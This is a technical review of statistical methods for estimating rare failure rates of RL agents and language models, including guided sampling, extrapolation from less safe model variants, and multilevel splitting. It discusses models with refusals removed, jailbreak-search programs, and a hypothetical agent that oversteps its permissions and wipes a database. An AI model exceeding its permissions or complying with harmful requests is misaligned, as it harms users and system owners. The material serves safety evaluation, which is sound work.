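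Suppose the predictor scores awkward poses 1 and ordinary poses 0.01, and the average score is about 0.02. The tester draws about 500,000 poses to get 10,000 episodes and discards the rest. This takes little compute because scoring a pose doesn't require a simulation. About half of the poses kept are awkward, and the finished agent falls from about 5 of those 5,000. Each fall counts as 0.02 of a fall, so the total is 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 gives the true rate of 1 in 100,000. With plain sampling, 10,000 episodes would have only about a 10% chance of containing any falls.

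The scores differ by a factor of 100, although the failure probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000. If the scores were proportional to the failure probabilities, 99% of the test would consist of awkward poses and the tester would see about ten falls instead of five. But a fall from an ordinary pose would count as about 100 falls instead of two, and these rare, heavily weighted falls would make the average squared error exactly as large as with plain sampling. Here the scores are proportional to the square root of the failure probability, which minimizes the error and makes it about 25 times smaller than with plain sampling.

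A poor predictor makes the method slower without changing the average result. Suppose the predictor reverses the risks, scoring ordinary poses 1 and awkward ones 0.01. A test of 10,000 episodes would include about one awkward pose, and only about one such test in 500 would produce a fall. Over many tests, the estimates would still average 1 in 100,000, because each fall from an awkward pose would count as about 99. The average is wrong only if the predictor gives a score of zero to a situation in which the agent can fail, which excludes that situation from the tests.

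### How many episodes it saved

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, and how quickly each method found a single failure.

| | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes for an estimate, plain sampling | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| Episodes for an estimate, guided sampling | 15,000 | 750 |
| Reduction for an estimate | 34 times | 15 times |
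| Reduction for finding one failure (median) | 3,100 times | 198 times |

The figure for plain sampling roughly matches a simple calculation. At one fall in 110,000 episodes, the humanoid would fall on average between four and five times in 510,000. If the expected number were smaller, the chance of seeing no falls or only one would be well above 5%, and either result would put the estimate outside the factor of three. The same calculation implies that the car failed about once in 2,300 episodes.

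Guided sampling needed about 15,000 episodes, a twentieth of the roughly 300,000 used to train the humanoid, and the predictor's records came from that training. The precision is modest, though, because an estimate within a factor of three of a true rate of 1 in 110,000 could be anywhere from about 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 330,000.

Finding a failure is much easier than estimating a rate. To find one fall, a tester can try only the highest-scoring poses, which would take a few dozen episodes for the humanoid. Estimating the rate also requires testing poses that look safe, because there are so many of them.

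### Replaying old failures

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which skips the predictor and runs the finished agent in the exact situations where its predecessors failed. This sometimes found no failures, perhaps because the agent had learned to handle those situations later in training. Replaying past failures also can't produce an unbiased failure rate, because it never tests situations missing from the records.

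In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) got more mixed results from replay. They trained agents to park a car, walk as a humanoid and drive round a track, and compared ways of choosing 100 situations to test. Their version of Uesato and colleagues' method generates many random situations and runs the ones the predictor scores as most dangerous. Their own method makes small changes to old failures, using the predictor to decide what to change.

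| How the situations were chosen | Parking failures | Humanoid failures | Driving failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replay of old failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |
| Uesato and colleagues' method | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Changing old failures (version that found most) | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Training failures were clearly informative about the finished parking and driving agents. For the humanoid, the older method beat random choice by a statistically significant margin, but the gain was so small that both averages round to one failure. Yet the humanoid's predictor was the most accurate of the three, catching 48% of the failures in a held-out set of training records, compared with 17% for parking and 12% for driving. Biagiola and Tonella attribute the small gain to the humanoid's starting pose, which has 47 continuous settings, so random generation rarely hits a dangerous combination. Another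 possibility is that the predictor learned which starting poses make weak humanoids fall, but the finished one mostly falls from others. Their test can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a predictor can be accurate on old failures without finding many new ones.

Biagiola and Tonella then trained more robust agents in easier environments. Replay found 1, 1 and 2 failures, and random choice found 1, 1 and 0. The parking and driving agents had only 17 and 13 usable training failures, too few to train a good predictor, so they backed off a second time and predicted near-failures. For driving, they measured how far the car strayed from the middle of the road, and for the humanoid, how close its body came to the height that counts as a fall. Searches guided by these measures found 10 and 12 failures, compared with 3 each when the predictor learned only from actual failures.

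For parking, they used the length of the episode, and the search found 3 failures with either predictor. A long episode may mean that the agent struggled or that the parking space was far away.

### Failures that weaker agents never had

The factorisation fails if an agent's weak spots change as it learns. It clearly fails for the earliest agents, which act almost at random and fall from nearly any pose. Biagiola and Tonella therefore left out the first 30% of training when they reused old failures.

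Later changes are harder to filter out. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) examines a small language-model agent at three stages of training in four simulated environments. The agent's most common types of failure shifted in all four, although some errors persisted through every stage in the two more complex environments. The types describe why the agent failed rather than where it started, so this shift is only indirect evidence that g changes.

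Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, compared systems with similar and different weak spots. In one experiment, a program learned to move a simulated pedestrian so that a car with a blind spot would hit it. Over ten versions of the car, the blind spot narrowed from 30 degrees to 6 but kept pointing the same way. Anything hidden from a later car was also hidden from the earlier ones, so coverage was complete. In some cases, reusing what the program had learned from earlier cars cut its training by more than a factor of ten.

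They also tested agents that moved around a simple grid and had similar ability but failed in different ways. With these agents, the same method of reuse could take longer than starting from scratch. A modified version, which learned to translate between one agent's failures and another's, needed up to 50% less training than starting from scratch.

Underestimating the failure rate is worse than a slow search because the tester may not notice it. Suppose sideways gusts follow a bell curve, and a robot has learned in training to brace against gusts from the left in a way that makes it easier to knock over from the right. It falls if a gust from the left exceeds 4 standard deviations or a gust from the right exceeds 3. The weaker agents fell mainly in gusts from the left, so the tester draws gusts from a bell curve centred on a gust of 4 standard deviations from the left.

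About half of the episodes end in a fall, and after reweighting, the estimate settles near 3.2 in 100,000, which is the correct rate for gusts from the left alone. Gusts from the right knock the robot over 1.35 times in 1,000, so the true total is about 44 times the estimate. The search doesn't exclude those gusts, but each draw has only about a 1 in a trillion chance of producing one strong enough. This is the under-coverage problem again. The estimate is still correct on average over all possible tests, but in any test someone could run, it would almost certainly be too low.

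*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved a general version of this result. It also showed that the error calculated from the test's own data can look acceptable, because that calculation uses only the failures the search has found. The same weakness appears with language models, where Angell and colleagues use a deliberately less safe version of a model in place of a weaker agent.

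### Safeguards

Uesato and colleagues recognised this limit and suggested running plain sampling in parallel. In the gust example, 10,000 ordinary episodes would produce about 14 falls, almost all caused by gusts from the right, and the tester would see that the guided estimate was wrong. If the tester splits the budget evenly between the two methods, finding a first failure takes at most about twice as many episodes as plain sampling alone.

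The check is much weaker for rare failures. Suppose a tester ran 15,000 ordinary episodes, matching the number of guided episodes for the humanoid, and saw no falls. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 2 in 10,000, which is 22 times the humanoid's actual rate. An undiscovered way of falling could be many times more common than all the known ones together, and the check could still miss it.

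*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) draws some situations from the guided distribution and the rest from the ordinary one. If half come from each, no failure can count as more than two, so a single unexpected failure can't throw the estimate off by a factor of thousands. But a failure that the guided half misses is counted only if it turns up in the ordinary half.

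Engineers who test automated vehicles often choose dangerous scenarios using models of other drivers or vehicles, which may not behave like the vehicle under test. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines several of these models and adjusts their weights as results arrive from the real vehicle. This helps when at least one model shares the vehicle's weaknesses.

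Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the failure rate rather than the exact rate. Their program learns a boundary wide enough to enclose every failing situation, then estimates how often a situation falls inside it. If the program learns the boundary badly, the bound is too high but still valid. The guarantee holds only if making a dangerous situation more extreme never makes it safe, which may not be true for a learned agent.

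On real roads, the reweighting becomes a source of error. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses choosing test drives with more hazardous conditions and correcting the results afterwards. The tester decides how often each condition occurs in a simulator, but has to measure it for real driving. If icy roads are twice as common as the tester assumes, every failure on ice will count for half as much as it should.

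## Language models: measuring a less safe version first

Safety training can make a failure so rare that a test of ordinary size contains no examples. But the developer usually has a version of the model from before that training, or a variant with weaker safeguards, and the failure may be common there. A tester can measure the failure on the less safe version and use the result to estimate its rate in the safer one. Uesato and colleagues similarly used earlier versions of their humanoid, but only to choose starting poses. With a language model, the tester can also calculate the exact probability of any given answer under both versions.

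The target is the probability that a given prompt elicits a failure from the safe model, and the proxy is the probability of the same failure in the less safe version. Some researchers use scaling, which extends a trend from one model to the other. Others use guided sampling, which draws answers from the less safe model and uses importance sampling to correct for the difference between the models.

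### A straight line between two models

Pernice and Aranguri described a scaling method in a May 2026 post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a modified version that seldom refuses harmful requests.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri ran both models on the same text and blended their scores:

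blended score = α × (safe model's score) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's score).

Setting α to 0 gives the less safe model, and 1 gives the safe one. Values in between give a continuous range of blended models without further training. Once a blended model's rate of complying with a harmful request was below 50%, the logarithm of that rate fell roughly linearly as α rose.

Suppose the blended model complies 30% of the time at α = 0.6, 3% at 0.7 and 0.3% at 0.8. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by ten, so the line reaches 3 in 100,000 at α = 1. A thousand rollouts at each of the three measured points would contain about 300, 30 and 3 failures. A thousand rollouts of the safe model would have a 97% chance of containing none.

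There is some reason to expect a straight line. If compliance depended on a single token, such as whether the answer began with "Sure" or "Sorry", each equal step in α would multiply the odds of "Sure" by the same factor. Small odds nearly equal probabilities, so the logarithm of a low rate would change by about the same amount at each step. The line has to bend as the rate approaches 100%, so the fit leaves out rates of 50% or more. But a full answer involves many such choices, which together need not produce a straight line. Pernice and Aranguri present the straight line as an observed pattern that may not hold in other settings.

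The program starts near the safe model and moves towards the less safe one, drawing 10 rollouts per step, until at least half of a step's rollouts comply. It then moves back with 13 to 100 rollouts per step, stops when a step produces no compliance, and fits the line. If fewer than two steps have any compliance, it uses a default of one in a million. This happened for fewer than 1 prompt in 100.

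### What the thirtyfold saving measures

Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, and drew 100,000 reference rollouts of the safe model for each. They took the requests the model never complied with in 100 rollouts and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Their method separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

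The measure of success was AUC, the ranking score that Harpaz and colleagues used for side effects. The thirtyfold saving is therefore good evidence that the method can pick out the riskier prompts, but it doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates were. The post shows fitted lines for some randomly chosen prompts but gives no overall figure for the error in the rates.

The two groups also depend on the grader, which was another language model. If the grader wrongly flagged one refusal in 100,000, about 63% of the prompts the model never complies with would end up in the wrong group.

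### Rate and slope from one batch

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) did measure the error in the rates. They also found a way to get the line from a single point.

In the main example, a model has to write code that compares two secret values, such as a stored password token and the one a user supplies. An ordinary comparison can take slightly longer when more of the two values match, which gives an attacker a way to guess them. A secure comparison takes the same time however much they match. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B further to write the secure version. 2,000 rollouts of each model typically contained no failures either before or after this training, so they could not show whether it had helped. Settling the question by counting failures took a few hundred thousand rollouts.

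The path runs from the newly trained model through the original one and continues in the same direction until the failure is common. The researchers first fitted a line through four hand-picked points. This took about 87 times fewer rollouts than direct counting, and the estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of both counted rates. The researchers attributed part of that success to luck.

The full method chooses one point along the path automatically. The program draws answers at many points and, without any grading, calculates how far their probabilities have drifted from the original model's. It uses this drift to guess where the failure rate is high but still rising in a straight line. The researchers then grade 1,024 new rollouts at that point.

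The share that fail gives the rate. The slope comes from the same failures. The failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that count as failures:

P = p(first failing answer) + p(second failing answer) + ...

A small step along the path changes each of these probabilities by its own percentage, which the tester can calculate from the two models' token probabilities. Suppose there are only two failing answers. The first has a probability of 6%, which grows by 3% of itself in one small step, to 6.18%. The second has a probability of 2%, which grows by 1%, to 2.02%. The total rises from 8% to 8.2%, a relative increase of 2.5%.

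The tester can get the same 2.5% from a sample. Three quarters of the sampled failures will be the first answer and one quarter the second, so their average growth is 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 1% = 2.5%. In general, writing g for the slope of the logarithm of an answer's probability,

slope of log P = (sum of p × g over all failing answers) / P = average of g among failures.

The tester never has to list all the failing answers, because they appear in the sample in proportion to their probabilities. The estimate for the target model is then

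target rate = (rate at the measured point) × e^(−slope × distance).

In the password example, 124 of 1,024 rollouts (12.1%) failed at a point 4.5 steps from the original model. If the natural log of the failure rate fell by 2 per step toward the original model (an invented slope), the original model's rate would be 0.121 × e^(−9), or about 1.5 in 100,000. Overstating the slope by 10% would make the estimate about 2.5 times too low. If the line bends, the error in the log of the estimate can grow with the square of the distance. The tester can estimate the bend only at the measured point.

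Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts of at least five failures each, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. Of these estimates, 37 were within a factor of three, and a typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.4. When both methods used the same number of graded rollouts on 32 of the targets, a line through four points was typically off by a factor of 2.1 and the single batch by 1.35.

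The 41 estimates leave out one pair of models. At the point the program chose for that pair, 698 of 1,024 rollouts failed, and the method now gives no estimate when more than half of the rollouts fail. Without this rule, the two estimates for the pair would have been 10.8 and 71 times too high. The researchers added the rule after drawing the pair's reference counts, so a stricter score would include these two estimates and be 37 out of 43.

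The method mainly reduces the amount of grading. For the short pieces of code, it graded about 14,300 rollouts but generated about 50,200. That helps a lot if an expert has to read every answer, and less if a program can check them.

### Reweighting answers from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues used guided sampling, weighting each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the safe and less safe models.

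A very unsafe model fails often, but its failures may be quite unlike the safe model's, which makes the weights uneven. As a compromise, the researchers varied how unsafe the second model was, blended its token probabilities with the safe model's, and sometimes let the safe model finish an answer that the unsafe one had started. They chose one combination using a tenth of the requests and applied it to all of them.

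With this method, they matched the results of plain sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for two milder faults, flattery and made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where the fault was rarest.

The evidence is thin for the rarest failures. The reference for each request was a count from 10,000 samples, which may not include a single failure if the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left requests with a count of zero out of the comparison. Even a count of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 18 in 10,000.

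A later test by other researchers was less favourable. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with a new one on three types of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 samples per run, the older method's average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. These failures weren't especially rare, with rates of about 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%.

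But in the first case, only 2.3% of the answers drawn from the less safe model were harmful, slightly fewer than from the safe one. In the second case, 1.9% were harmful, about half the safe model's rate. The less safe model is meant to fail more often, so its tuning probably didn't work on these requests. The result is therefore weak evidence against the method when it is well tuned, but it shows that a tester can't assume the tuning will be good.

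Liu and colleagues also changed the definition of failure after sampling. They used a tiny model that writes children's stories and counted a story as toxic if a classifier scored it above a threshold. At the original threshold, the reweighted estimate was within about 3% of the true rate. They then lowered the threshold in three steps to include milder toxicity, reusing the same samples. The estimates were 20%, 36% and 58% too low, because the second model had learned to produce stories that met the original definition and wrote too few of the milder ones. A developer who reused old samples after revising a safety policy would have the same problem.

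### Events as rare as one in a billion

Researchers can check estimates of much rarer events only if they can calculate the true probabilities. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* covers 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. In most of these events, a particular token appears in a text of 10 to 50 tokens.

That choice makes a precise reference possible. At each step of an ordinary rollout, the model gives the probability that the chosen token comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears or the text ends gives a number whose expected value is exactly the probability of the event. Every rollout contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears, and the references for the rarest events had a standard error of only about 1%.

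The method trains a separate altered model for each event, rewarding it for making the event more likely and penalising it for drifting from the original. The penalty gets stronger when the weights become too uneven. For events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 128 sampled texts after training were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the truth. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling to reach the same accuracy, including the computing used for training. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead repeatedly alters a sampled text to reach unusual ones, but in the same tests this approach produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

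The savings were smaller for events that combine several tokens. When three tokens had to appear in a fixed order, estimating the rarest event (about 1 in 800,000) took 1,152 samples. Estimating an event three times as common took 4,096 samples when the tokens could appear in any order, because an event that can happen in more ways is harder to cover. For the more common combinations, training took so much compute that plain sampling needed less overall.

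The tests also used a training signal directly tied to the event, the probability of the chosen token at each step. For an agent that might wipe a database, a tester would need a substitute, such as the probability of a delete command. That signal would miss an agent that destroyed the data by overwriting it, and the altered model might rarely fail in that way.

### A straight line or full coverage

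A tester can apply both extrapolation and reweighting to the same batch of failures. Reweighting works however much the line bends, but it leaves out any kind of failure missing from the batch. Extrapolation can account for those failures, as long as the total rate keeps falling at the pace measured in the batch.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared the two. On short pieces of code, where a failure usually takes one form, both were typically off by a factor of about 1.35. They then tested complete functions, which can fail in several ways. For each function they measured coverage, here the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the failures from the less safe models. The table shows seven of their twelve results and gives each estimate as a multiple of the counted rate. "Earlier" and "later" refer to stages of the same security training.

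| Task | Counted rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| File conversion, step 8 | 10 in 100,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| File conversion, step 9 | 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Signed login token, later | 110 in 100,000 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| Encryption, earlier | 390 in 100,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Key generation, later | 9 in 100,000 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
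| Key generation, earlier | 720 in 100,000 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Reweighting came close to the counted rate when coverage was high. With no coverage, its estimate was 1.3% of the counted rate in one case and 11 times the counted rate in another, where a single rare failure with a huge weight dominated the estimate. The calculated 95% interval for the low estimate ran from 0.8% to 2% of the counted rate, so it did not show how far off the estimate was, which is the problem that Arief and colleagues described.

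Extrapolation was much more accurate for the later encryption model, with an estimate 1.31 times the counted rate, but this was partly luck. The estimates for the earlier and later encryption models come from the same line, which starts at a point where 30% of rollouts failed. Between that point and the earlier model, the actual rate fell by a factor of about 77 but the line fell by a factor of only 15, so the estimate for the earlier model was five times too high. Between the earlier and later models, the actual rate fell by a factor of about 33 but the line fell by a factor of 125, which almost cancelled the first error.

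An auditor can't use the coverage to choose a method, because calculating it requires already knowing the safe model's failures. Reichherzer and colleagues found those failures by direct counting, with up to 200,000 rollouts per model, and the purpose of these methods is to avoid that count.

A large gap between the two estimates is a sign to the auditor that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which estimate to believe. For the later encryption model, extrapolation gave a figure 100 times higher than reweighting and was nearly right. For the pair of models that the researchers left out, extrapolation would also have been far higher, but reweighting was nearly right. Taking the higher estimate as a precaution would not always work either. For file conversion at step 9, both estimates were too low, by factors of 8 and 24.

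### Does the less safe model fail in the same ways?

The file conversion task shows how two versions of a model can fail differently. The program has to read a file that a stranger uploaded, and loading it unsafely could let the stranger run code on the server. Training taught the model to use a safe loader instead. In the direct counts for steps 8 and 9, every failing program used the safe loader but failed the security test because it didn't catch the error that the loader raises on a malicious file. None of these failures showed that a stranger could run code, but the benchmark counted them, and the less safe models rarely wrote programs that failed this way.

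One more step of training, from 8 to 9, lowered the extrapolated estimate from about 9 in 100,000 to about 1, while the counted rate fell only from 10 to 8. The two estimates come from different batches, and the counts contain only five and eight failures, so chance could explain some of this. But this pattern would be expected if the training kept suppressing the unsafe loader without affecting the missing error handling.

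A failure that safety training doesn't change affects both methods. Suppose, for example, that safety training makes an agent far less likely to leak data on request but doesn't change how often it leaks data by messaging the wrong person.

| | Less safe model | Safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks on request | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Leaks by mistake | 5 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Total | about 10% | 6 in 100,000 |

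In 1,024 rollouts of the less safe model, about 100 leak on request, and there is a 95% chance that none leaks by mistake. If none does, extrapolation gives a leak rate of about 1 in 100,000 for the safe model, a sixth of the true rate, even if the rate of leaks on request falls in a perfectly straight line. Reweighting gives the same answer. Both methods miss the mistakes that cause five sixths of the safe model's leaks.

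In the other 5% of tests, at least one leak by mistake appears. Such a leak has a weight of 1, which raises the reweighted estimate to at least 16 times the true rate.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives a formula for how much reweighted estimates vary. Let r be the failure rate of the model that supplies the samples, and let D measure how far its mix of failures differs from the safe model's, with 0 for a perfect match. For n samples, the variance relative to the square of the true rate is

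(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

In the data-leak example, r is about 0.1, so the first term is only 9. D is about 1,390 because one model leaks almost entirely on request and the other mostly by mistake, which makes the second term about 13,900. The bracket therefore comes to about 13,900, compared with about 16,700 for plain sampling of the safe model. Using the less safe model cuts the number of samples needed by only about a sixth, even though it leaks more than 1,600 times as often.

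The tester can't estimate D reliably from the batch, because D can appear close to zero if all the sampled leaks are leaks on request.

Removing a model's refusals can also change behaviour unrelated to refusing. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open models with modified versions that seldom refuse. The models predicted whether shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall, a task that gave them nothing to refuse. Across 21,600 decisions, the modified versions predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for one model and 7.4 for the other. Stated confidence fell in one modified version and rose in the other.

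Reweighting corrects for such differences on average, but the weights become less even. Extrapolation does not correct for them. If a side effect of the modification changes how often the model fails, it also changes the slope of the line, and therefore the estimate for the safe model.

### Short answers, fixed prompts and small models

The answers in these tests were mostly short. The tests on token presence used answers of 10 to 50 tokens, and the code that Reichherzer and colleagues tested was usually a few dozen tokens long. An agent working for an hour may write tens of thousands of tokens.

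Long answers are a particular problem for reweighting, because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. Suppose the two models' probabilities typically differ by 5% per token, at random. Over 50 tokens the weights stay fairly even, and 1,000 sampled failures give about as precise an estimate as 880 equally weighted ones. Over 5,000 tokens the weights become so uneven that a single failure would usually account for most of the estimate.

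Real models don't differ at random, and a tester can train the second model to stay close to the first. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the efficiency gain over plain sampling fell only from about 1,750 times at 10 tokens to 950 times at 50, for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. No one has shown that the decline stays this slow up to 5,000 tokens.

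Each estimate also applies to one prompt or a small fixed set of prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings can change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how often the model will fail in use.

All the models were small and openly available, and the researchers needed both versions' full token probabilities. A developer has these for its own models, but an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a finished product does not. Angell and colleagues tested only single-question conversations with models that answer without reasoning first. They suggest extending the method to longer conversations by simulating the user, but the estimate would then also depend on how realistic the simulated user is.

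## Language models: reaching a rare output through intermediate steps

A tester without a less safe version of a model can still learn from runs of the original that get partway to a failure. Multilevel splitting, a method from statistical physics, treats a rare event as the last in a chain of events that starts with more common ones. The tester estimates the chance of each event given the one before it, then multiplies the estimates.

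Suppose a tester scores how close each run comes to failure and marks six levels on that score, the sixth being failure itself. If one run in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of the runs that reach each level goes on to the next, the chance of failure is (1/10)^6, or 1 in a million.

1. Start 1,000 runs and count those that reach the first level, which will be about 100.
2. Save each of those runs at the moment it reaches the level, and discard the others.
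3. Copy the saved runs until there are 1,000 again, and continue each copy with fresh random choices.
4. Count the copies that reach the second level, and repeat up to the sixth.

This takes at most 6,000 runs. If the copies behave independently, the estimate has a standard error of about 23%. Direct counting would need more than 18 million runs to be as precise.

An event tree for a nuclear plant also multiplies conditional chances, but with a language model the tester can measure every one of them on the system itself. In the earlier example of an agent that oversteps its permissions, the 1 in 1,000 chance that an overstep leads to a wiped database had to come from outside the test. A tester who can save the agent's run at the moment of the overstep and restart it from there many times can measure that chance directly.

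The tester borrows the score. The shared-structure assumption is that failures mostly come from runs that already score highly.

Errors in the step estimates multiply too. If each of six steps is estimated at 12% when the true rate is 10%, the final estimate is too high by a factor of 1.2^6, or about three. If each is estimated at 8%, the final estimate is about a quarter of the true rate. Errors due to chance partly cancel, because some steps come out high and others low, but an error with the same cause at every step, such as an unrealistic simulator, does not.

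### A task with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a task to test such methods on events with known probabilities. They fed random text to a small language model and asked how often its top choice for the next token would be one particular token. The model always gives its top choice, so all the randomness is in the input, whereas the methods in the previous section fixed the prompt and let the answers vary.

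The experiments used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, including random English words, Spanish, Python code and hexadecimal characters. Reference probabilities came from running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. The 256 target tokens for each combination of model and input kind had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually not produce the target token even once.

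Two of Wu and Hilton's methods search for inputs that produce the target token, then use importance sampling to correct for the skewed search. Both use the score that the model gives the target token to measure how close an input is to producing it. The first method treats each position in the input separately, and makes a token more likely there if it tends to raise the target's score. The second changes an input one token at a time in a random walk that favours higher scores, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score together. They adapted the second method from a program that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

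Their main alternative records the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, just before it chooses a token. The method splits each set of activations into two parts that contribute about equally to producing the target, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method counts how many of these would produce the target, so it doesn't need to find a real input that does.

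This extrapolation assumes that the two parts vary independently. If each part is strong enough in 1 in 10,000 inputs, the method estimates that both are strong enough in 1 in 100 million. The true figure is higher if the same inputs tend to make both parts strong, just as a shared cause can make backup pumps fail together. It is lower if inputs that make the first part strong tend to make the second weak.

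Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. The position-by-position search did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, where the effect of one token depends more on the others. A cruder form of extrapolation fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score. It was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

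However, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. They did this partly because their scoring rule could not handle estimates of zero, which were common. Their ranking therefore compares the estimates after a correction that someone testing for real failures could not make.

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

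Ordinary squared error is a poor guide for tiny probabilities. If the true rate is 1 in a million, an estimate of zero gets a penalty 81 times smaller than an estimate of 10 in a million, though zero is the more dangerous mistake. Wu and Hilton instead used a rule that depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate:

penalty = (true rate / estimate) − ln(true rate / estimate) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, an estimate ten times too high gets 1.4, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty.

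Scoring by the squared error in the logarithm would treat the two mistakes equally, but a tester could expect a better score by reporting something other than their honest estimate. Suppose a tester thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The chance that the next run fails is the average of the two, about 5 in 10,000, but the tester would expect a better score under the squared-logarithm rule by reporting 1 in 10,000. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the honest average always gives the best expected score, and Wu and Hilton's rule is proper.

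*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* turns their rule into a family of proper rules with an adjustable setting, α. The penalty is the integral of

|t − true rate| / (t + ε)^α

over all values of t between the estimate and the true rate. The paper then rescales it so that being wrong by a given factor costs about the same however rare the event is. The tiny constant ε keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite. Leaving ε out, the penalties for an error of a factor of ten are as follows.

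| α | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Wu and Hilton's rule) | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 |

The paper suggests 1.5 for neutral comparisons between methods, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, where false alarms matter much less than missed dangers.

### Splitting inside the model

The same paper applies multilevel splitting to Wu and Hilton's task. Text is awkward to split because changing one token can change the output completely, so the program works on activations, which it can adjust by small amounts. It measures progress as the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. When this difference reaches zero, the model outputs the target.

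The program starts with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs. It sets the first level so that about 40% of them pass, then copies those that pass until there are 2,000 again. It tries 900 small random changes on each copy, rejecting any that would take it below the level, and then sets the next level in the same way. At 40% per step, reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 steps.

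The random changes have to produce activations that the model might really have, so the program needs a description of typical activations. The researchers fitted a heavy-tailed distribution, which allows for more extreme values than a bell curve. Errors in this fit can affect the estimate at every step. Over 23 steps, estimates that are each 26% too low give a final figure about 1,000 times too low. In a check on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal input, 11 of the 12 final estimates were off by at least that factor with a bell curve, compared with one with the heavy-tailed distribution. Some of the activations the program finds may also not correspond to any possible input.

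The table gives the average penalties on the full task, without Wu and Hilton's correction. Lower is better.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| Extrapolation | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| Position-by-position search | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
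| Random-walk search | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

The two search methods ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but now rank last, mainly because they often found no input that worked and so gave an estimate of zero. The researchers had also fixed a bug in the extrapolation program, which improved its results. The penalty for an estimate of zero depends on the choice of ε, but the comparison between splitting and extrapolation changed little over a wide range of values of ε.

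Splitting does better than extrapolation when the scoring rule penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, except on the two-layer model, where the two methods are nearly tied. Extrapolation does better when the rule penalizes underestimates more, because its estimates are usually too high, especially for the rarest events. A developer could therefore make either method look better by choosing the rule after seeing the results.

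The reference probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of 48%. But splitting had lower penalties even for tokens with 50 to 200 occurrences, whose reference probabilities are much more precise, so noise doesn't explain its advantage. For tokens with at least 2,000 occurrences, a probability of about 5 in 10 million or more, extrapolation did better on the two larger models.

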